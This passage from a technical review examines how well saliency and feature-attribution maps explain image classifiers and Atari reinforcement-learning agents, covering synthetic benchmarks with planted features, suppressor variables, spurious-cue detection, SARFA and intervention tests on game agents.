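The blanking test doesn't rule out that a network uses the absence of a digit as evidence, because a blank block still shows that no digit is there. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes pictures with a watermark at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other. A network could look only at the top edge and recognise the second class by the missing watermark. A map that highlighted the empty edge would then correctly show what the network used. In BlockMNIST, the absence of a 1 at the top is likewise evidence for class 0, because two of the three equally likely remaining cases (0 at the top, 0 at the bottom and 1 at the bottom) belong to that class.

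Zhou and colleagues therefore accept highlighting anywhere that a planted feature could have appeared. In BlockMNIST that could be anywhere in the image, so every map would pass. This rule is too lenient for someone who wants to find the digit, but it shows that the right answer in such a test depends on what the map is meant to identify.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input solves the ten-coordinate problem because the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is zero everywhere except the third coordinate, so multiplying the gradient by it leaves only that coordinate. The same multiplication would not zero out the patch in BlockMNIST, which has bright lines.

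A smaller example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each block has two pixels, the digit is (1, −1) for class A and (−1, 1) for class B, and the patch is always (1, 1). The network adds the first pixel of each block and subtracts the second. The values for a picture of class A are as follows.

| | Digit's block | Patch's block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
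| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Sum over the block | 2 | 0 |

The patch contributes nothing to the score, so blanking it leaves the score unchanged. But gradient times input highlights both blocks equally if the heatmap uses absolute values. Adding up the signed scores in each block picks out the digit, much as blurring improved the maps for grids of photographs.

Shah and colleagues tested five methods on BlockMNIST and judged the maps by eye. The methods included Integrated Gradients, which is closely related to gradient times input, but not gradient times input itself.

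| Method | Standard network, digit at top or bottom | Standard network, digit always at top | Adversarially trained network, digit at top or bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion | Both blocks | Digit only | Digit only |
| LRP on the MLP | Both blocks | Digit only | Digit only |
| LRP on ResNet-18 | Both blocks, sometimes only the patch | Both blocks | Still highlights the patch |

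Occlusion uses no gradients but also shows leakage, so leakage is not limited to gradient-based methods. The two-pixel example suggests a reason, since blanking the whole patch leaves the score at 2 but blanking one of its pixels changes the score to 1 or 3. Covering part of the real patch may similarly leave lines that look more like one digit than the other.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared two networks whose tasks depended on different parts of the same pictures, so they did not have to specify exactly how important a region was. They pasted ten kinds of object at random positions in ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures for each combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene. The networks' accuracies show that the first relied on the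 object and the second on the scene.

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object network's maps should therefore give the object's region higher scores than the scene network's maps do. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. The input gradient showed little difference, and guided backpropagation highlighted the object's edges for both networks.

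Yang and Kim then used only the scene network to check whether the object got a lower score than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and the input gradient did best. In a third test, they added a dog to a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until its presence hardly changed the logits. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the input gradient still gave the region a much higher score with the dog than without it in over 80% of the pictures.

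The input gradient's success in the third test is compatible with its failure on BlockMNIST. A map does well in the third test if it stays the same when something irrelevant appears, and a leaked gradient can do that. In the ten-coordinate network, the gradient has the same pattern for every input, so it would pass this test even though it highlights four places that carry no information about the label.

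Yang and Kim also varied how useful a dog was for recognising bamboo forests by changing how many of the ten kinds of scene had dogs. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing them lowered accuracy on those pictures from 97% to 78%. When at least seven kinds of scene had dogs, removing them lowered it by at most 2 points. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect, while those of the other saliency maps changed much less. The 19-point drop shows that this network used the dog when it was a good clue, although Zhou and colleagues fairly object that, in this design, a network may not use an informative foreground if the background is sufficient.

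### Random labels and planted artefacts

Zhou and colleagues made sure that a network used the planted feature by assigning random labels to photographs of two bird species, so that the birds themselves were useless for predicting the label. They then altered the photographs that had one of the labels by blurring them, changing their brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network could achieve much more than 50% accuracy only by detecting the alteration.

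They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70% reached more than 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all of a map's absolute scores should have fallen in the region where the alteration could appear. None of the five methods tested (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates each part's average contribution across different combinations of parts, did best. It put 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. A random map would have put 40% there, so SHAP found the artefact, and its average score per pixel was about 3.3 times as high inside the region as outside.

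The maps also failed to reflect what the networks learned. A network had to rely more on the artefact as its accuracy improved during training, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear and consistent rise in the region's share. Maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the networks needed both to separate the classes.

In another experiment, the labels agreed with the bird species for a fraction r of the pictures. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among contributors, gives the altered region at least 1.5 − r of the total, or 90% when r = 0.6. When the alteration was a watermark, the share that the input gradient gave this region stayed within that range for pictures with a watermark, but not for pictures without one.

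### Inputs that only cancel noise

Most of these tests assume that a map should leave a region dark if the region carries no information about the label. But, as with the retraining tests, a network may need such a region to cancel noise. Suppose one pixel shows the object plus twice the glare, x₁ = z + 2n, and a second shows only the glare, x₂ = n. The network recovers the object by computing x₁ − 2x₂ = z. Its gradient is (1, −2), so the second pixel appears twice as important as the first.

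An input like the second pixel is called a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a linear problem with two features and finds that several explanation methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) notes that the score can be arbitrarily high. In the glare example, if the first pixel contained 100 times the glare, the gradient would be (1, −100). In photographs, background that captures the general lighting could act as a suppressor.

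*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a method that highlights suppressors can't be used to find confounders, since it doesn't distinguish inputs that are related to the label from inputs that aren't. The paper adds that changing a suppressor has no effect on the target in the real world. But the network depends on the suppressor, so highlighting it is an error only if the map is meant to show predictive relevance.

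For a linear model, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs removes the suppressor. If z and n are independent and have variance 1, the matrix has rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (1, 0). *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this kind of correction to nonlinear models. Its method approximates the model linearly around one input and converts the weights of that approximation. In tests on the XAI-TRIS images, where the positions of Tetris-like shapes mark the informative region, the method consistently outperformed the others and reduced false positives.

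### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps respond to what a network has learned about a feature or only to how much the feature stands out. They trained convolutional networks to separate 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In another, half of each had the watermark, and in a third, none did. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

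| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| On half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first network's performance dropped when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so it had clearly learned to use the watermark. But all five methods (DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP) gave similar maps for all three networks. When a test picture had a watermark, the watermark's pixels got about twice the picture's average score. The same area got about the average score in pictures without a watermark.

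Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two networks, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. An edge filter also highlighted the watermark.

Some of this highlighting may still describe the networks correctly. The third network was trained without watermarks, but its AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1% when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermark affected its output. The second network may have used the watermark as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, so their comparison would miss changes of sign, and they did not test the plain input gradient.

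Reversing the colour code gives stronger evidence that the methods respond to the picture itself. The watermark brightened the pixels it covered. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on images where dark pixels had high values instead of low ones, and these networks performed about as well as the originals. But the watermark now lowered the area's scores for Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant, and for Integrated Gradients with the first two networks. DeconvNet and the other LRP variant still highlighted the area, probably because they respond more to edges.

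A second study used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with brightness as the planted clue. Only DeconvNet produced maps that seemed to reflect the clue. It gave the lightness channel more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only when brightness had predicted the class in training. For every other method, the importance of the lightness channel rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, regardless of what the network had learned.

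### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks disagree about how to determine the correct explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that an explanation derived from a dataset may not describe an imperfect trained network, and accepts such explanations only when researchers build the network by hand. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also criticises explanations that ignore the model, but favours tests that change parts of an image and record how the prediction responds.

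*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses trained networks and images designed so that only the object helps predict the class. The images show filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't predict the shape, so any highlighting there counts as an error. Some shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for coarse methods such as Grad-CAM.

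Even for a handmade network with known weights, there isn't always a single right answer about which parts of an image matter. In the network with two-pixel blocks, the patch matters if we blank one pixel but not if we blank both. Anyone designing a benchmark that alters images has to choose which changes to make, and that choice can determine which saliency map scores best.

Success on these images also may not carry over to other tasks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of networks that detect AI-made images. The paper limits this conclusion to that task, because several methods have beaten a random baseline at explaining object classifiers.

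### Looking for an unknown cue

People often use saliency maps to find out whether a network relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

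They first tested whether each network used the cue by adding it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They then used SSIM to compare maps from the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

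| Question | Maps compared | Result for a good method |
|---|---|---|
| Can it confirm a known cue? | Spurious network's map of a picture with the cue, and a map marking only the cue | Similar |
| Can it warn of an unknown cue? | Both networks' maps of a picture without the cue | Different |
| Does it raise false alarms? | Both networks' maps of a picture with the cue | Different |

When the researchers knew what to look for, the methods could detect the tag and the stripes, but they did less well with the blurred background. They also tended to indicate falsely that normal networks relied on the cue. None of them reliably revealed an unknown cue. The comparison for unknown cues can underrate the methods, because a network that learned the cue may use ordinary features when the cue is missing. Correct maps of that network and a normal one would then look alike.

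Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw its predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, including SmoothGrad maps. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

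No explanation helped the uninformed group detect the networks that relied on a cue. SmoothGrad did not help the informed group either, even though they knew about the cues. The only method that helped them measures a network's response to a concept the user specifies, and it worked only for visible cues.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation at this task and concludes, more optimistically, that some may reveal unknown cues. This is consistent with the study with people, since explanations can contain information that viewers would miss.

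Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking for a suspected visible cue by taking pictures that contain it and computing maps for the class it would favour. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before examining the real network, developers train another network that has to use a known artefact and check that their chosen method highlights the artefact.

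## Saliency maps of Atari agents

A classifier labels one image at a time, while a reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of choices that affect what it sees next. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the latest frames of a video game, and picks an action, such as moving left. The environment then changes and sometimes gives the agent a reward, usually points in the game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

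Most research on saliency maps of agents uses Atari 2600 games, which the agents play from the screen's pixels. Their networks have convolutional layers like those of image classifiers, but they output scores for actions instead of classes. In a deep Q-network (DQN), an action's score is its Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The trained agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. In an actor-critic network, the actor outputs a logit for each action, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current state. Researchers can apply saliency methods for classifiers without changing them, using Q-values or the actor's logits in place of class logits.

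### What an action-discriminative map would have to show

A Q-value combines two quantities:

Q-value of an action = value of the state + advantage of the action

The state value reflects how well the game is going and is the same for every action. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than the average action. Only the advantages determine which action the agent chooses, so the state value plays the same role as fur in the cat-and-dog model.

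Suppose an agent in a maze can go left, go right or stay. The table gives its Q-values for the full frame and for the same frame with one object erased.

| Erased object | Left | Right | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Score display | 1 | 0 | −1 | Left |
| Food on the left | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Ghost on the right | 2 | 3 | 0 | Right |

An action-discriminative map for "left" should highlight the food and the ghost, because the agent would go right if either were missing. It should not highlight the score display, which affects all three actions equally. A map of the Q-value for "left" wrongly highlights the score display and misses the ghost, which affects only the value of going right. A map of the difference between the Q-values for "left" and "right" avoids both errors.

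### Blurring one patch at a time

Early studies of agents mostly used the input gradient, which this literature often calls the Jacobian. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found its maps generally poor. They argued that the gradient can point towards physically meaningless changes, which produce frames the game would never display. They illustrated this with example maps but did not measure it.

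Their own method blurs a small patch of the current frame and measures how much the actor's logits change. If M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades towards its edges, the altered frame is

frame × (1 − M) + blurred frame × M

A blurred ball is still there, but the agent is less certain where it is. The patch's saliency is

S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − zₐ′)²

where zₐ is the logit of action a for the original frame and zₐ′ the logit for the altered one. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result to the size of the frame. They made a second map for the critic from the squared change in its estimate.

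This formula adds up the changes for all the actions, so it gives the same map whichever action we want to explain. In the maze, it would give the food and the ghost 2 each and the score display 1.5, so the map would highlight the ghost but make the score display look almost as important. Squaring also removes the signs, so the map can't show which action an object favours.

Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to study actor-critic agents in six games. Their Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it first lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen. But while the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and did not highlight the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game was predictable. However,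 the agent has a memory and the method blurs only the newest frame, so the ball could still have influenced the agent through earlier frames.

The maps also helped find faults. In Ms. Pac-Man, a weak agent's map did not highlight the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that the agent received a reward of zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

They also tested the method by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. For some agents, these pixels indicated the action that a strong expert agent would most likely take. Control agents got random hint pixels. Both groups learned to imitate the expert and scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints from the controls. This is good evidence that the method can find a region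 that an agent depends on, but it doesn't establish that the method can show which action the region favours.

Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Without saliency maps, 35.5% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that relied on the hints. After the students watched the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% chose the other. The control agent's gain was only seven students. The study also had no group that watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the change may have come from the second viewing.

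### Six methods in Breakout and Seaquest

Gradient-based methods did better in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020), although not at explaining actions. Rosynski et al. trained four types of agent, two based on DQN and two actor-critic, to play Breakout or Seaquest. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots fish, collects divers and has to surface for oxygen.

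They compared four existing methods and two new ones. G1Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation's rule of discarding negative signals, and G2Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map. They called a map "stable" if its highlights appeared in most frames of a video.

| Method | What Rosynski and colleagues saw |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | Noise mixed with the important objects |
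| Guided backpropagation | The best and most stable maps, showing most objects |
| Grad-CAM | Stable, but often inverted, and missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers |
| G1Grad-CAM | Very clear for one Breakout agent and one barely trained Seaquest agent, but nothing for the best Seaquest agent |
| Guided Grad-CAM, G2Grad-CAM | Very unstable |

Guided backpropagation helped the researchers find programming errors that the game scores had not revealed. One of their networks computed the state value and the advantages in separate branches. It was scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, but the maps for the value branch were strong and chaotic. They found a wrongly connected layer and an error in how the network merged the branches. In another network, the maps showed that learning had stopped after the first three layers. Replacing the layers above them fixed the problem.

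G1Grad-CAM maps showed early signs of learning. One agent's maps already highlighted fish after 325 games, when it was still choosing 75% of its moves at random to explore. Its rewards did not show that it was learning until about 1,500 games.

Rosynski and colleagues then looked for a link between the maps and the agent's actions. They expected Grad-CAM to emphasise a particular fish when the submarine was chasing it or fleeing from it. Neither Grad-CAM nor G1Grad-CAM did this. The maps highlighted objects that the agent recognised, but did not emphasise the ones that mattered more for the action it chose.

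An agent can recognize an important feature without having learned how to act on it. One agent never learned to surface in Seaquest, but the guided backpropagation map for its value branch still highlighted the oxygen bar when oxygen ran out. The bar helped the agent predict that the game was about to end.

Grad-CAM's failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rosynski and colleagues mostly applied it to the first convolutional layer, where the maps looked best. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM was much worse at distinguishing classes in the early layers of classifiers. In the Atari agents, however, maps from later layers were less precise and more often inverted. Rosynski and colleagues also looked for a link between the maps and the agent's actions by eye. They did not compare maps for different actions in the same frame or measure whether removing a highlighted fish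 changed the action.

### Guided backpropagation and edges

Rosynski and colleagues also claim that guided backpropagation does not act like an edge detector in agents, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues had suggested for classifiers. Some evidence comes from a Seaquest agent that had learned to stay at a fixed depth and shoot left or right at whatever appeared there. Its guided backpropagation map strongly highlighted a fish at that depth but hardly marked the fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have outlined all of them.

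However, they judged the maps by eye. Their tables of experiments cover different agents, games, layers and stages of training, but no weight randomisation test. The closest comparison is between the barely trained and fully trained Seaquest agents. In the barely trained agent's guided map, highlights had already begun to form around the objects, which could reflect either early learning or the objects' edges.

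Rosynski and colleagues' explanation for the negative values in the maps also weakens the claim. They noticed that positive values on an object often had negative values around them, and compared this with the Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector. A simple version of the filter multiplies each pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours, so a single bright pixel on a black background produces a similar pattern, with 4 at the pixel and −1 at each neighbour. They argue that guided backpropagation detects whole objects instead of edges, but many Atari objects are only a few pixels wide, so an edge filter would also highlight most of a small object.

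The fish at different depths suggest that the guided map depends on what the agent has learned. The map could still hardly change with the action, just as a classifier's guided map can depend on the trained weights and hardly change with the class.

### Resetting an agent's weights

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight randomisation test on agents. They trained a DQN on each of four games, randomised its layers from the output down, and compared the maps for 1,000 states per game. Their results show that the test is practical for agents, but can't settle the dispute over guided backpropagation, because they tested only methods that alter the input and measure the effect on the output.

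Most of the five methods produced maps that depended clearly on the weights. The exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blur method. When Huber and colleagues reset the output layer, its maps changed little. To find out why, they changed one part of the method at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up changes for all actions, made the maps much more dependent on the weights.

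A short calculation suggests why. The output layer multiplies the activations below it by a matrix of weights, W. If blurring a patch changes those activations by d, it changes the Q-values by Wd, and the blur method's score is ½|Wd|². Suppose we replace W with independent random weights that have mean zero and variance σ², and there are n actions. The average score is then

½ n σ² |d|²

The random weights only scale the average by a constant, so the map mainly shows how much each patch disturbs the last hidden layer. If the trained weights respond about equally to most kinds of disturbance, the map looks much the same before and after the reset. The change in a single action's Q-value is a weighted sum of the entries of d, so it can grow, shrink or change sign when the weights change.

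LIME's maps also seemed to change little on one of the three similarity measures, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues think this is because LIME scores the same patches of pixels before and after the reset, so the borders between patches stay in place.

### SARFA

Measuring one action's Q-value makes a map depend on the action, but such a map still includes the state value. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a method called SARFA to remove it. It alters part of the input and combines two measurements, which Huber and colleagues write as follows:

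Δp = P(chosen action) before − P(chosen action) after

K = 1 ÷ (1 + KL)

S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp)

P is the softmax of the Q-values, so the state value cancels. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's probability when an object is removed. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the removal changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, and K is high when this divergence is low. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only if both are high. An object gets a high score if removing it makes the chosen action much less likely without changing the balance among the others.

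For the maze, the three ways of scoring an erased object give these results.

| Erased object | Sum over all actions | Chosen action's Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Food on the left | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Ghost on the right | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |

SARFA is the only method that ignores the score display and highlights both the food and the ghost. It gives the ghost a lower saliency score partly because erasing the ghost changes the balance between "right" and "stay". That is hard to justify when explaining why the agent went left instead of right, because the ghost changes the difference between the Q-values of "left" and "right" as much as the food does.

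Puri and colleagues also applied SARFA to chess, where it can produce a separate map for each of the best moves in a position. They compared the highlighted pieces with those experts considered important. Huber and colleagues object that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a more direct comparison with gradient methods. It colours each piece of food near an agent by the action that the food most supports. In its example, SARFA and a method that covers parts of the input both linked all the food to the west with going west. The gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, linked some food to actions that could not reach it. A map that distinguishes actions should avoid this kind of error, but the evidence is a single visual example.

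Huber and colleagues tested SARFA by starting with a black frame and restoring its pixels 84 at a time, in the order given by each map. If a map is good, the output it is meant to explain should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve of output against pixels restored. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, which includes the state value, and that action's advantage over the average action. The table gives some of the average areas, which are comparable only within a row.

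| Game and output | Black patches, chosen Q-value | SARFA with black patches | Blur method | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
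| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

SARFA had the best advantage scores in three games, but in Breakout a version of LIME scored higher, at 0.71. For Q-values, SARFA did much worse than simply covering patches in black. Huber and colleagues' example maps fit this result. None of the SARFA maps they looked at for Pac-Man highlighted the game's score, while the other methods' maps often did. The game's score helps to estimate how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose the next move.

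SARFA's success depended on what replaced the hidden pixels. When the test started from random noise instead of a black frame, SARFA with black patches had lower advantage scores than a random map in all four games. With blurred patches, SARFA scored above the random map in every game, but it did worse in the test with black frames. Even in a game, then, what it means to remove a pixel depends on what replaces it. Painting an object black works like deleting it in many Atari games because the background is black, whereas random noise adds things the agent has never seen.

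### Moving the objects in the game

Most claims based on saliency maps of agents have not been tested this way. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. All 46 of these claims treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had more direct experimental evidence. For one of these, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside it. The agent did not collect the pellet.

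Greydanus and colleagues' account of the Pong shot is among the 43 claims without such evidence. Some claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims by changing the game and recomputing the saliency maps. They used actor-critic agents playing versions of Breakout and Amidar in which the researchers could move objects or alter the score. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Each test used three kinds of map, one based on the input gradient, one on blurred patches and one on masked objects.

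| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks | Shift or mirror the wall, sometimes with the ball and paddle | The tunnel's saliency depended on where it was |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, fix or count down the score | Play got worse to varying degrees, but the score's saliency stayed similar |
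| The Amidar agent spots nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or farther away | Saliency hardly changed with distance |

The tests supported none of the three claims. In the enemy test, the correlation between distance and saliency in the masked-object maps was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies. The blur maps could mislead someone who watched only ordinary play, because nearer enemies tended to be brighter over 1,000 frames, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and had no consistent sign.

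The score test is less clear. Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency and got coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27 for the masked-object maps. They call all but one statistically insignificant, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, so the maps did not track how badly the agent played.

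A claim based on a saliency map can fail even when the map is correct. The Amidar agent played worse when the displayed score changed, which suggests that the score did affect its decisions, as the maps indicated, and the mistake may have been in the explanation of how the agent used the score. The Breakout agent may respond to a gap on one side of the wall without recognizing tunnels in general, in which case a correct map would change when the gap moved. Huber and colleagues also object that these tests can't separate a faulty map from a faulty interpretation. Atrey and colleagues' advice to use saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then test them by experiment, holds in either case.

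### Attention during training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) followed this advice by combining saliency measurements with behavioural tests. They used LRP to compute maps for a fixed set of 50 frames, added up the scores on each object and averaged them over the frames. They call an object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it. The frames stayed the same throughout training, so an edge detector would have given the same result every time, and any change in attention had to come from the network's weights.

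They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. In Breakout, all the agents' attention soon shifted from the bricks and the score toward the ball and the paddle, before their rewards improved noticeably. This fits Rosynski and colleagues' observation that maps can show learning before rewards do.

The algorithms' attention later diverged. DQN and its variant QR-DQN ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the bricks' colour. As their attention had indicated, the DQN and QR-DQN agents were the ones harmed. They lost nearly all of their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

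In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues added another ball to Pong. Hitting it earned a reward in one version of the game but not in the other. The agents paid more attention to the added ball when it earned a reward and to the original ball when it didn't. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball they had paid more attention to, even when the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

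These results are better evidence than a few selected heatmaps, but Beylier and colleagues made the game heatmaps with the positive-only LRP rule, which in classifiers gives almost the same map for every class. They repeated their main findings with the input gradient, SmoothGrad and the blur method, so the patterns do not depend on LRP alone. However, the attention scores are averages over many frames, and in the actor-critic agents they come from a layer that the actor and the critic share. The scores can show that an agent depends on the bricks, but not whether the bricks made it move left instead of right in a particular frame.

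## Why networks trained with reinforcement learning may lack such features

Rosynski and colleagues saw no link between their agents' saliency maps and the actions the agents chose, even though an agent that plays well must respond to something that separates good moves from bad ones. The agents' visual features may be too simple to produce recognisable maps. Each action's score may consist mostly of the state value, which is the same for every action. Or the agents may see too few kinds of situation to learn general features. These explanations for the missing link are inferences, because the papers they draw on were mostly written to explain other things.

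### Images that excite an action

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise one output of a network. With image classifiers, the resulting image often contains recognisable parts of the class. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried it on a DQN agent and got images that raised the output but looked nothing like the game.

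The search is so unconstrained that it usually needs a regulariser, a rule that favours natural-looking images. Rupprecht and colleagues tried smoothing each change to the image, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and applying Gaussian blur. They also randomly shifted, rotated, rescaled and cropped the image between steps. All of these methods produced similarly bad images, and the researchers concluded that the agent's features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct meaningful ones.

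This conclusion comes from comparing the agent with classifiers that differ from it in training method, input images and usually size. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) makes a closer comparison, between two agents that both learned Seaquest from rewards. The images for DQN's Q-values were again uninterpretable, but an image for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN with the same convolutional design, seemed to show the submarine and the seabed. Each of Rainbow's outputs gives the probability of a particular amount of future reward, and this image was for a low amount. The comparison covers one run of each agent, but it suggests that training with rewards does not always lead to uninterpretable images.

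Such and colleagues also found a unit in a third agent that responded to submarines. But the edge filters in the agents' first layers never seemed as crisp as those of image classifiers. The researchers suggest that Atari games may lack the visual complexity of photographs. If so, the simple features would result more from the games than from reinforcement learning.

### Why failed images are indirect evidence

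A network can have a simple feature and still produce a correct saliency map. Suppose it finds the ball in Pong by applying the Laplacian edge filter (4 times the pixel minus its four neighbours) and a ReLU at every pixel, then summing the results. In a black frame with a one-pixel white ball, only the ball's position gives a positive result, so the input gradient is 4 at the ball and −1 at each neighbour, which correctly marks the ball. But the image that maximises the sum is a checkerboard, because every white pixel then has four black neighbours. The two results differ because activation maximisation searches all possible images, while a saliency map describes the network's response near one real frame.

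Srinivas and Fleuret's classifiers with the most recognisable generated images also had clearer gradient maps than the standard classifier. But clearer maps do not necessarily show the features that distinguish one class or action from another.

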